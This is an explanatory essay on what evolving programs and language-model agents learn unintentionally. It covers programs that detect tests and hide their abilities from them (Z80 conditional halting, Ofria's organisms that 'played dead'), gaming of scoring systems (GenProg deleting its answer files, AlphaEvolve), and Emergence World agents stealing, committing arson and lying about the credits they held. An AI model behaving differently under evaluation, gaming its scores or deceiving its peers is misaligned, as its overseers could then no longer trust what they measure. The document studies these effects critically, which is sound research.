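
### Easy tasks as stepping stones

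A program usually interacted with a neighbour in its own niche, but 5 percent of the time its partner came from anywhere in the population, which let code move between niches. The harder tasks required this exchange. Without it, programs solved nothing beyond linear polynomials such as 2n, and with 50 percent exchange, they did worse on the harder tasks.

A larger population did not make up for isolation. The researchers gave each task its own isolated population, 32 times the size of a niche, and in some runs also rewarded answers that were nearly right. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest.

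Ancestry records showed that solutions to hard tasks tended to descend from particular easier niches. One common path went from 2n to n² + n, then to 2n² + n and on to cubic polynomials. When Cicala and colleagues set tasks in that order by hand, populations did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than with the more obvious order n, n², n³. They acknowledge that the records show which solved niche last supplied material to a lineage, not which niche supplied the code that solved the next task.

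Having to evolve replication made programs worse at solving problems. In a comparison system that copied programs automatically, more than 96 percent of runs solved the typical quadratic task, compared with about 50 to 60 percent when programs had to copy themselves. On cubic tasks, the rates were 21 to 31 percent with automatic copying and 4 to 7 percent with self-copying. Self-copying programs reached their solutions by more varied routes, but that variety did not help them solve more problems.

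### Programs that behave differently when tested

The experiment also penalised slow programs. A program that passes the test interacts with probability

1 − C × k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions it executed during the test and C sets the size of the penalty. At the usual C of 0.3, a program that runs for the full 512 instructions has a 70 percent chance of interacting, and one that stops after 26 has a chance above 98 percent. As the penalty rose, programs ran for fewer steps, mainly because they evolved to halt once the answer was ready.

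In a minority of runs, programs halted during the test but kept running during interaction, when they had to copy themselves. They could do this because the system puts the input in register D during the test but sets D to zero during interaction. The input is zero in only one case out of 16, so a nonzero value in D means that a test is under way. Some programs evolved a jump that depends on this value.

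One program that calculates n² uses the same difference to skip copying during the test. Two of its bytes form the copy instruction LDIR, but in a test the processor reads them as part of the instruction before them, so no copying happens. When D is zero, a jump lands one byte into that earlier instruction, and the two bytes run as LDIR. The system discards any copy made during the test, so the program loses nothing by skipping it and saves 32 to 46 steps. At the usual penalty, this raises the chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points.

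Register D differed between the two situations, and selection favoured code that responded to the difference. A program can do this without understanding that it is being tested. Anyone who studied such a program only through the test would see it stop without copying anything, and would be wrong about what it does the rest of the time. Conditional halting became more common as the penalty increased, though the correlation was weak (0.21 across 800 runs).

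### What this implies for ordinary computers

Replicators can arise without a designer, and the Z80 results show that this can happen even in a language that wasn't invented for the purpose. But the Z80 programs ran under unusually favourable conditions. The simulator executes whatever bytes it contains and places each program directly beside another that it can overwrite. Memory wraps around, so a program that runs past the end starts again at the beginning, and every address is valid. The replicator that Mordvintsev's group traced depended on this wrapping and on the values that the simulator put in the registers at the start.

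An ordinary operating system removes most of these advantages. It normally stops programs from writing into each other's memory or executing data as code, and shuts down a program that uses an invalid address. To spread there, a replicator would need far more specific code than a copying loop, because it would have to create files or processes through the operating system or reach other machines over a network.

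By the formula for P, a replicator that needed ten more specific bytes than one in BFF would be 256^10, or about 10^24, times rarer. Finding one would take about a million billion years at a billion random programs a second. Intermediate steps can shorten such a search, as they did in Amoeba and on the Z80, but only where partial replicators can survive and spread. Random fragments of code have little chance to do either on an ordinary computer.

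These odds apply only to code that starts as noise. If a program already contains working routines for copying files or opening network connections, much less has to arise by chance for it to copy itself.

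## How much can an evolving population learn, and how fast?

A population can learn about its surroundings even if none of its members do, because selection changes which genomes are common. But it learns slowly. If half of each generation leaves no offspring, selection adds at most one bit of information per generation, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. An individual with a good sensor can take in more than that in a single step.

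### What selection stores in a genome

When changing an instruction stops a program from reproducing, selection removes the changed copies, and that position in the genome stays the same across the population. Where an instruction does nothing, mutations accumulate until every instruction is equally likely at that position. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) used this contrast to define physical complexity, the amount of information a genome holds about its environment.

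For each position i, they calculate the entropy H(i), which measures how much the position varies:

H(i) = −Σ p log p

Here p is the frequency of each possible instruction at that position, and the base of the logarithm is the number of instructions in the language. H(i) is 0 when every program has the same instruction there and 1 when all instructions are equally common. The complexity of a genome of length L is then

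C = L − Σ H(i).

A genome with 40 fixed positions and 60 completely random ones has a complexity of 40 instructions. Avida had 28 instructions at the time, so a position where any of five would work equally well has an entropy of 0.48 and counts as about half an instruction.

The measured complexity depends on the environment as well as the genome. Adami and colleagues give the example of a bacterium whose complexity is almost a million base pairs in the nasal passages but nearly zero in most other places, where it cannot survive.

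A population of 3,600 Avida programs, all kept to 100 instructions, went through a major improvement between generations 2,991 and 3,194. Over that period, the complexity of its most successful genome rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions. A choice among 28 instructions is worth up to 4.8 bits, so the gain was about 27 bits, or one bit every seven or eight generations. The estimate is rough. It comes from testing which mutants still worked, and falls by almost half if mutants that did better than the original are left out.

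Adami and colleagues also argue that, under certain conditions, complexity cannot fall. In a large population adapted to a fixed environment, a mutation that corrupts useful information lowers fitness, so selection removes it. They compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that sorts molecules by letting only some through. In this analogy, mutations are like random measurements of the environment, and selection keeps only the informative ones.

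This argument requires asexual reproduction and a fitness that depends only on a program's own code. The second condition rules out Tierra, where a program's success could depend on the parasites around it. Complexity is also harder to measure in a population with several species. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* points out that if all the genomes are pooled, adding species lowers the calculated complexity, so it is more sensible to measure each species separately and add the results.

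### How much one generation can add

Suppose a type makes up a share p of the population and has fitness w, and the average fitness is W. Its share in the next generation is

p′ = pw/W.

The information gained, summed over all types, is

I = Σ p′ log₂(p′/p).

The term log₂(p′/p) is the number of times a type's share has doubled, so I is the average number of doublings, weighted by the new shares. If all types are equally fit, no share changes and I is zero.

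Now suppose only the better half of the population reproduces. Each surviving type doubles its share, so the gain is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Luck reduces this. If a quarter of the survivors come from the worse half, the gain is

0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits.

Harsher selection can add more, but the survivors then have to leave more offspring to keep the population from shrinking.

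If a type starts as one in a thousand and eventually takes over completely, the gain is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This figure compares the last generation directly with the first, because gains calculated separately for each generation don't add up to the total. The time this takes depends on the type's advantage. If it reproduces twice as fast as its rivals, the ratio of its numbers to theirs doubles every generation, so it reaches half the population after ten generations and 99.9 percent after twenty. With an advantage of 5 percent, it needs about 280 generations to reach 99.9 percent.

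Only part of the gain is information about the environment. When a successful genome takes over the population, its useless instructions spread with it and temporarily look as fixed as the useful ones. Adami and colleagues' estimates of complexity overshot after each improvement, then settled as mutations randomised the useless positions again.

A Tierran genome can hold very little data. Each position holds one of 32 instructions, or 5 bits, so the 80-instruction ancestor can hold 400 bits, equivalent to 50 characters of plain text. Filling it from nothing would take at least 400 generations at one bit per generation, or about 3,000 at the pace measured in Avida. The 22-instruction program that evolved in Tierra can hold only 110 bits, so a population can become much better at copying while its genomes hold less. In *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, Adami (1995)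 treated whole Tierra populations as learners and found that their rate of learning depended on factors including the mutation rate and population size.

### How recombination changes the rate

These limits assume that each offspring inherits its whole genome from one parent. Recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents, can raise the limits considerably, as the physicist David MacKay showed in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In MacKay's model, a genome is a row of G binary digits, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population gains at most about one right digit per generation through mutation alone, but with recombination it can gain a number proportional to the square root of G.

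Suppose a genome has 400 digits, the capacity of Tierra's ancestor, each digit is right in half the population, and recombination has mixed the genomes thoroughly. The number of right digits per genome then averages 200, with a standard deviation of √400/2 = 10. The better half of the population averages about 208, so one round of selection adds about 8 right digits. Mixing the survivors' genomes restores most of the spread, so the next round can add nearly as many. Without mixing, the spread soon shrinks, and new variation has to come from mutations, which mostly do harm once a genome is more than half right.

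The model assumes that each digit helps or harms independently of the others. This is often untrue of program code, where an instruction may be useful only alongside several others, and mixing can separate them. Mixing has both helped and harmed digital organisms. The Z80 programs described earlier solved harder problems only when code could move between niches. Discover (2005) reports that Dusan Misevic of Michigan State University let newly made programs in Avida swap chunks of code. This helped populations escape lethal mutations, but they carried more harmful but nonlethal ones.

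### What happened when researchers rewarded logic

The best-known evidence on how populations develop complex abilities comes from Avida, where researchers can reward programs for performing computations. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Adami calls these rewards the most important difference from Tierra.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic operations. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the operations. A program that performed an operation correctly ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the simplest operations and 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. EQU takes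 at least five NANDs, plus the instructions that move data between them.

After nearly 16,000 generations, the results depended heavily on the rewards:

| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned rewards, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. However, 21.5 million random attempts can be expected to find only programs that turn up at least about once in that many tries, which corresponds to 24 bits. EQU needed at least 16 instructions beyond those already in the ancestor, and specifying 16 instructions from a set of 26 takes about 75 bits. That figure is too high, since many different programs can compute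 EQU, but it is far more than 24. Rewards for simpler operations divide the search into shorter ones, and selection preserves the result of each before the next begins.

In one population that Lenski's group examined, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, yet 35 of its 60 instructions were each necessary for EQU. Simpler operations also used 22 of those 35. The mutation just before the final one had disabled NAND, one of the simplest operations, and more than halved the program's fitness. Reversing that mutation in the first EQU program eliminated EQU, so the ability depended on a change that selection would usually have removed.

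No single simpler operation was essential for evolving EQU, because each was missing from at least one of the 23 parents of the first EQU programs. Competition for rewards also seems to have helped. Discover reports that when Ofria repeated the experiment with rewards that shrank as more programs received them, every population evolved EQU, in a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that this was because several species could then coexist, which gave evolution more starting points.

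Abilities can also disappear when the rewards stop. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes programs that could perform many operations and then evolved in a world that rewarded only the operation EQU. Their descendants lost most of the others. But the descendants of two ancestors always kept OR, and often improved at it as they improved at EQU, which suggests that the two operations shared code.

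The researchers decided what was worth computing, but they didn't supply the code. The 23 populations evolved different ways to compute EQU, using between 17 and 43 instructions. I therefore think the biologist Francisco Ayala was only partly right when he told O'Neill that "Computers can give you only what you put in". Lenski's group anticipated a related complaint, that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps.

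### Remembering a path and learning a signal

A program can compute EQU the same way throughout its life, but when it follows a path, the right move depends on what it has just encountered. An individual can collect this kind of information far faster than selection can. A sensor that returns one of 16 equally likely values supplies 4 bits per reading, while selection acts on only one result from an entire life, the number of surviving copies. But readings are useless without code that stores or acts on them, and in Avida that code has to evolve.

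In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) gave each program its own grid with a winding path on it. A sensing instruction returned different numbers for an ordinary path cell, a left turn, a right turn, and a cell off the path. Each new path cell doubled the program's bonus, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling. The programs evolved on only four paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns, and each program got one at random.

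The sensor read only the current cell, so the researchers assumed that a program could not detect the end of a path without stepping off it. In one of the 50 populations, a program evolved that counted its steps on right-turn paths and turned back at the end without stepping off.

The researchers then tested the program on new paths. When they lengthened a familiar right-turn path, the program turned back too early, at its usual distance. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it took the first turn the wrong way and never reproduced. Its genome contained a distance that suited its ancestors' paths, but no general way to find where a path ends. That distance got into the genome because programs that turned back at the right point left more copies, and no sensor had ever supplied it.

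*The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) describes later Avida programs that learned during their own lives. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution of learning is key to better artificial intelligence*, a program that made a wrong turn corrected itself, connected the signal it had seen with the right direction, and then completed the trail without another mistake. Some programs could relearn when the researchers switched the signals partway along the trail.

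If a signal is equally likely to mean left or right, a program that turns the wrong way learns one bit, as much information as a population gains when selection removes its worse half. The program's offspring inherit the code for learning what the signal means, but each must learn the meaning for itself. Such code is an advantage wherever signals change meaning too quickly for selection to keep up. It does not evolve easily, though, and Ferguson and Ofria (2023) describe associative learning in Avida as a "rare yet evolvable trait".

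### Evolution without a training objective

In all these Avida experiments, researchers chose the tasks and rewarded them. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) set no tasks or rewards in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies. Each agent has a small neural network that turns sensor readings into actions such as moving, eating, attacking and reproducing. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce an offspring, which receives a copy of its network with small random changes.

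The networks have no memory and do not change during an agent's life. Agents change only through mutation, as the project's leader, Aaron Walsman of Harvard's Kempner Institute, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* A typical network has about 22,000 weights of 16 bits each, so an agent's genome can hold roughly 360,000 bits, or 900 times as much as Tierra's ancestor. At one bit per generation, selection would need 360,000 generations to fill it.

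In one set of experiments, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents in the water multiplied, and some wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on land, which left less and less for the agents in the water. In a typical run where agents had no compass, the last one died after about 185,000 steps.

In a comparable run with a compass, some agents began walking inland to eat the biomass and then returning to the water. They cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full two million steps. The researchers call this behaviour mining and count it as present once the biomass on land falls at least 10 percent below its peak. They ran each combination of compass and world size four times:

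| Grid size | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | Without compass: mined | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The compass has only four readings, so it supplies at most two bits per step. Its value also depended on the terrain. On a 512 × 512 island, all four populations with a compass mined and survived, but beside a lake two of the four died out. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west on an island always leads back to water, while no rule that simple works around a lake.

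World size mattered separately. To test whether large worlds do better only because each amounts to many small ones running at once, the researchers divided the same total area into 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones or 64 small ones. Mining evolved in every large world and most medium ones, but unreliably in the small ones, many of which died out. The researchers think larger populations try more mutations and also keep more variety, because a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world. Walsman adds that a large population is less likely to die out early from a harmful development.

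Vision helped too. In 512 × 512 ocean worlds, populations that could see a 7 × 7 patch around each agent averaged about 16,300 members, compared with 7,300 for populations with only a compass and resource sensors. A 3 × 3 patch was little better than no vision, and a 9 × 9 patch was no better than 7 × 7. Agents with vision also attacked a third as often and killed about twice as many agents per attack. The kill rates are harder to interpret because blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack could succeed without good aim.

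The designers had influence even though they set no objective. They made biomass necessary for reproduction, let it build up on land and decided which agents got a compass. But nobody rewarded trips inland or specified how agents should make them.

### When the sensors evolve too

Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, evolved virtual creatures whose eyes could change, unlike the sensors of Bejjani's agents. Each lineage started with one eye containing a single light receptor, and mutations could add receptors, add eyes or move them.

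The eyes that evolved depended on the task. Creatures that had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls evolved seven eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. Creatures that had to tell food from similar-looking poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each.

In another experiment, Tiwary and colleagues kept the second design and let only the pupil evolve. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but very dark. After 30 generations, they also allowed the material in front of the receptors to change shape and bend light. Performance dropped at first, but after about generation 50, focusing lenses evolved that let the creatures see sharp images with larger pupils.

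This experiment was much more supervised than the Kempner experiment. The researchers scored every creature on its task, and a standard optimisation algorithm used the scores to choose the next generation's designs. The creatures did not copy themselves. The results show which eyes suit which tasks, but they are weak evidence about what self-copying programs would evolve if left alone.

In the experiment, evolution determined the eyes and the network's design, but each creature had to learn all its behaviour. It started with an untrained network and practised for up to a million steps, receiving 1,350 numbers from its two 225-receptor eyes at each step. The genetic code for the eyes and the network's design allows more than 10²⁰ combinations, or about 66 bits. Practice could not make up for a poor eye. When the researchers held the sharpness of vision fixed, larger networks improved performance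 only up to a ceiling.

### What decides what a population acquires

An evolving population acquires information only if that information affects how many copies survive. Sensors matter for behaviour that has to change with circumstances, such as finding the way back to water. Facts that stay the same from one generation to the next can enter the genome without any sensor, as the length of a path did in Avida.

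The rule describes what is possible, and many populations fall short of it. More than half of those rewarded for all nine logic operations never evolved EQU, and some small beach populations died out despite having a compass. Populations also needed useful intermediate steps, and enough time and members to find them.

A population can learn from things its designers didn't mean to expose or reward. The Z80 programs that stopped early during tests and the Avida programs that "played dead" both used clues that nobody had meant to give them. But a fact about the outside world that reaches no sensor and has no effect on reproduction can enter a genome only by luck, however long the population evolves.

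## What do evolving programs learn that nobody intended?

Evolving programs have learned to score well without doing what researchers wanted, to behave differently when tested, and to use information that nobody knew they were receiving. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers. These results have different causes and need different fixes, though people often call them all cheating.

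### The organisms that played dead

When mutations are frequent, a digital organism can leave more descendants by copying itself faster or by having a genome that mutations rarely break. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) confirmed that selection then favours the group of related genomes with the highest average copying rate, which need not contain the fastest individual. Charles Ofria, who directed the Avida laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to study resistance to mutation separately. To do that, he tried to stop copying from getting any faster. Lehman and colleagues give the sequence of events:

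1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.
2. Copying rates held steady at first and then, unexpectedly, began to rise.
3. Ofria traced the problem to the numbers that Avida gives its programs to compute with. These varied in the main population but were always the same in the test. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's numbers, so they appeared unable to reproduce and the system left them alone.
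4. Ofria gave the test the same random mix of numbers as the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs now performed the tasks that earned them extra speed only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through.
5. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the run and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Holding back in one particular setting no longer helped.

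Ofria had told Discover a shorter version in 2005, in which the programs stopped processing numbers during the test. Lehman and colleagues write that the programs stopped copying. Either change would have hidden the programs' extra speed. Neither account gives the number of runs or shows the evolved code.

### Why this takes no foresight

Random mutation and Ofria's own filter are enough to explain the result, although he described the programs to Discover as if they saw a threat: "There's this thing coming to kill them, and so they avoid it". Mutants that copied faster everywhere failed the test, and the system deleted them. Mutants that were no faster anywhere passed but gained no advantage. Only mutants that copied faster in the population but not in the test could both pass and spread. The filter therefore selected for programs that responded to the difference between the test and the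 population, which they did not have to understand, like the Z80 programs described earlier.

The programs already read the numbers to compute with them, so a mutation only had to make some later step depend on what the numbers were.

The same reasoning applies to programs that performed a task only sometimes. If a program performs the task with probability p, it survives the test with probability 1 − p and then has an average advantage roughly proportional to p. Its expected advantage is therefore roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A program that passed once could also spread through exact copies without further testing, because the system tested only new mutants.

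In another case from the collection, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, expecting this to improve adaptation. Instead, the populations evolved to stop mutating. Most mutations do harm, so having fewer of them was an advantage in the short run, but a population without any could no longer adapt.

Malaria parasites have evolved to escape a test in a similar way. The most common rapid tests in Africa look for a protein called HRP2 in a patient's blood. Some parasites lack the gene for this protein, so the test can miss them and the patient may go untreated. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, found that parasites without the gene had almost identical DNA next to the deletion, which suggests that one deletion had spread recently under strong selection. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and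 PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that such parasites were already circulating in 2009, before these tests were widely used, so the tests could have favoured parasites that already had the deletion.

The parallel is limited because Ofria's programs changed their behaviour according to what they received, whereas these parasites always lack the protein and do not detect anything.

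### Rewarding the wrong thing

Many of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected arose because researchers rewarded something other than what they wanted, not because testing differed from normal operation.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and some programs evolved to sleep forever, which uses none.

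A third GenProg experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all the others.

Sometimes the researcher sets a sensible goal, but the simulator miscalculates how well a program meets it. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

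A program that always returns an empty list does so during and after the test, so anyone who checks its output can see the problem. To fix it, researchers have to change how they score programs or forbid certain actions, and Lehman and colleagues report that this eventually worked for GenProg. Hiding the test or randomising its inputs would not fix it.

The same problem occurs when a language model, rather than random mutation, changes the programs. In AlphaEvolve, a large language model proposes changes to the better programs in a population, and a scoring program, usually written by the user, evaluates the results (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes produces "meaningless progress". For example, a program may return an unexpected type of data that causes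 the scoring program to award a high score by mistake. This happens even though AlphaEvolve cannot modify the scoring program, so write protection, which would have saved GenProg's answer files, does not prevent it.

Selection in AlphaEvolve still needs no foresight, but the mutations are no longer blind. The language model that proposes them was trained on a lot of code and may suggest a trick because it resembles one in that code. Agents that rewrite their own code have also gamed their scores.

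### Using a channel nobody knew was open

In another of the collected cases, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated agents to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were which every generation, so that agents could not inherit the answer. Some of the best neural networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agents sensed. Food and poison always appeared in alternation, so the networks only had to reverse their response after each reward or punishment, without identifying the object.

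The score in this experiment was reasonable, but the order of the objects unintentionally revealed the answer. Randomising the order fixed this.

In physical hardware, the unintended information can come from outside the experiment. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. A computer used electronic switches to change the connections between the circuit's ten transistors. Layzell first rewarded only oscillation, but transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so there was nothing to select. He therefore also rewarded stronger output, even if it was just noise.

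Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Each fitness measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to earn the circuits a good score.

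The evolved radio involved two separate mistakes. The score rewarded amplification, which made receiving a signal useful, and the circuit board let the signal in. To support their explanation, Bird and Layzell also note that many of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive to electric charge that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

Other circuits came to depend on the laboratory's equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They started again after the computer reloaded the circuit, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

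Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had earlier evolved a circuit to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit could use 100 cells but no clock, even though each cell responds in at most 1/20,000 of the time that one cycle of the higher tone takes. Thompson randomized the order of the test tones every time, so the circuit could not use the kind of shortcut that the food-and-poison networks found.

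The experiment started from 50 random configurations and ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, producing a circuit that appeared to work perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

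The chip's designers had meant each cell to work with clean zeros and ones. But selection acted on how well the whole circuit performed, so it could preserve any physical effect that helped, even one outside the digital design. The unplanned connections in Thompson's circuit were between parts of the chip itself, whereas the radio picked up a useful signal from outside.

These effects help only while conditions stay much the same. When Thompson moved the population to another part of the chip, the previously best circuit performed about 7 percent worse. Another circuit in the population was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population regained perfect performance. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit could not succeed by relying on one chip's peculiarities.

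Bird and Layzell argue that a new sense of this kind cannot practically evolve in a simulation, because whoever writes the simulation decides which parts of the world exist in it and how they affect the organisms. A simulated circuit could not have received the computers' radio signals unless someone had programmed radio waves. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had developed its own sensor. In 1958 Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a dish of iron solution and rewarded useful growth with more electric current, until the threads could distinguish tones of 50 and 100 cycles a second.

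They argue that simulated organisms can learn only from what the simulation contains. But this can include clues its designer overlooked, such as the order of the food.

### How far to trust a collection of anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories of surprising results, received 90, and published a "greatest hits" selection of 32. People whose experiments went as planned had no reason to reply, and nobody knows how many experiments the surprises came from. The collection therefore cannot show how often evolving programs exploit a test, or which designs make this more likely. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of cases that surprise is common, but they also suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience it.

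Stories selected for being the most striking are a biased sample, but they can still show that something is possible if they are true. One true case of a program behaving differently during a test without understanding the test is enough to refute the claim that such behavior requires understanding.

Some of these stories are better supported than others. Thompson published detailed measurements, as did Bird and Layzell for their oscillators, but the story of the organisms that played dead rests on Ofria's own account. He told it to Discover 13 years before the collection appeared, which makes later embellishment less likely. The Z80 programs that halted only during tests are separate evidence that the same kind of behaviour can evolve, and the researchers in that experiment traced the code responsible.

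Retelling can also exaggerate a finding. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, and that outside that range its output was wrong a small fraction of the time.

The sample may also leave out many cases. Scientific papers usually report the final, successful version of an experiment, and researchers can only describe the exploits they noticed. Ofria, for example, investigated because copying rates rose when they should have stayed level. If a program exploits a test and the results still look plausible, its designers may record the run as a success.

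To measure how often something happens, researchers must choose which cases to examine before they know the results. Feleke and colleagues did this for malaria by testing 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities. They estimated that tests for HRP2 would miss 9.7 percent of infections with the parasite because of the missing gene, with regional figures from 1.1 to 14.9 percent. In a comparable study of digital evolution, researchers would choose a set of experiments in advance, inspect the winning programs from every run, and count the runs in which those programs had exploited something nobody intended.

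## What do language-model agents do when left alone in a simulated world?

Language-model agents in simulated worlds have passed laws, shared food, stolen, burned buildings and killed one another. The agents may have learned this behaviour from their models' training text, which contains many accounts of famines, robberies and elections, whereas Tierra's parasites must have evolved during the run. *The Energy Society* (2026), which presents another survival simulation, notes that such models can imitate people because their training data contains so much human behaviour.

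In most of these worlds the model's weights never change. Agents that run on the same model differ only in their prompts (the text they receive before acting) and their stored memories. If one agent attacks another, the cause may be the model's training, the prompt, earlier events in the run or, if agents reproduce, selection. The behaviour was acquired in the simulation only if it came from one of the last two.

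### Crime and survival in Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents with the same ten roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The team chose cheap models rather than the developers' best.

The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for moving, talking, voting and writing. They also received live weather and news and could search the internet. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by describing their achievements to one another and voting on who deserved a grant. They could amend the constitution or remove a member if 70 percent of agents approved. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but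 the agents had tools for all three.

The developers' own report, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these counts from one run of each town:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 |

The totals are rough. Akkil and colleagues' per-agent counts for the mixed town add up to only 237 crimes. They ran each town several times and report that the general pattern held, but they published numbers from only one run of each.

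Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* brought the experiment to a wide audience in September 2026. The crime counts do not support the headline's claim that the agents did these things to survive. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died within a week because they did not do what they needed to stay alive.

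The "self-destruction" refers mainly to Mira, an agent in the mixed town, casting the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in its diary. An agent with an overriding drive to survive would probably not do that, though one vote by one agent is weak evidence either way.

No town ever gained a new agent, so no traits passed to offspring and natural selection could not operate. Violence also began early. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim punched back in the same minute. Both facts count against the researchers' explanation, reported by Live Science, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities.

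The agents in the Claude town were less honest than its crime count suggests. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which Claude agents told others they had no credits and asked for some while still holding unspent ones.

An agent called Kade, which ran on Claude, committed no crimes in the Claude-only town. In the mixed town, another agent burned Kade's home twice, and Kade responded by threatening it once and stealing from it twice. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade may equally have reacted as it would have in any town after two arson attacks. Nobody burned its home in the Claude-only town, so comparing the two towns cannot show which explanation is right.

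### What the prompts asked for

The prompt told every agent "YOU WILL DIE" if its energy reached zero. Agents also had to maintain their "Influence". The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, then warned that violence was criminal. The arson tool came with the advice to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording presents the agent as a fictional character and suggests motives for arson.

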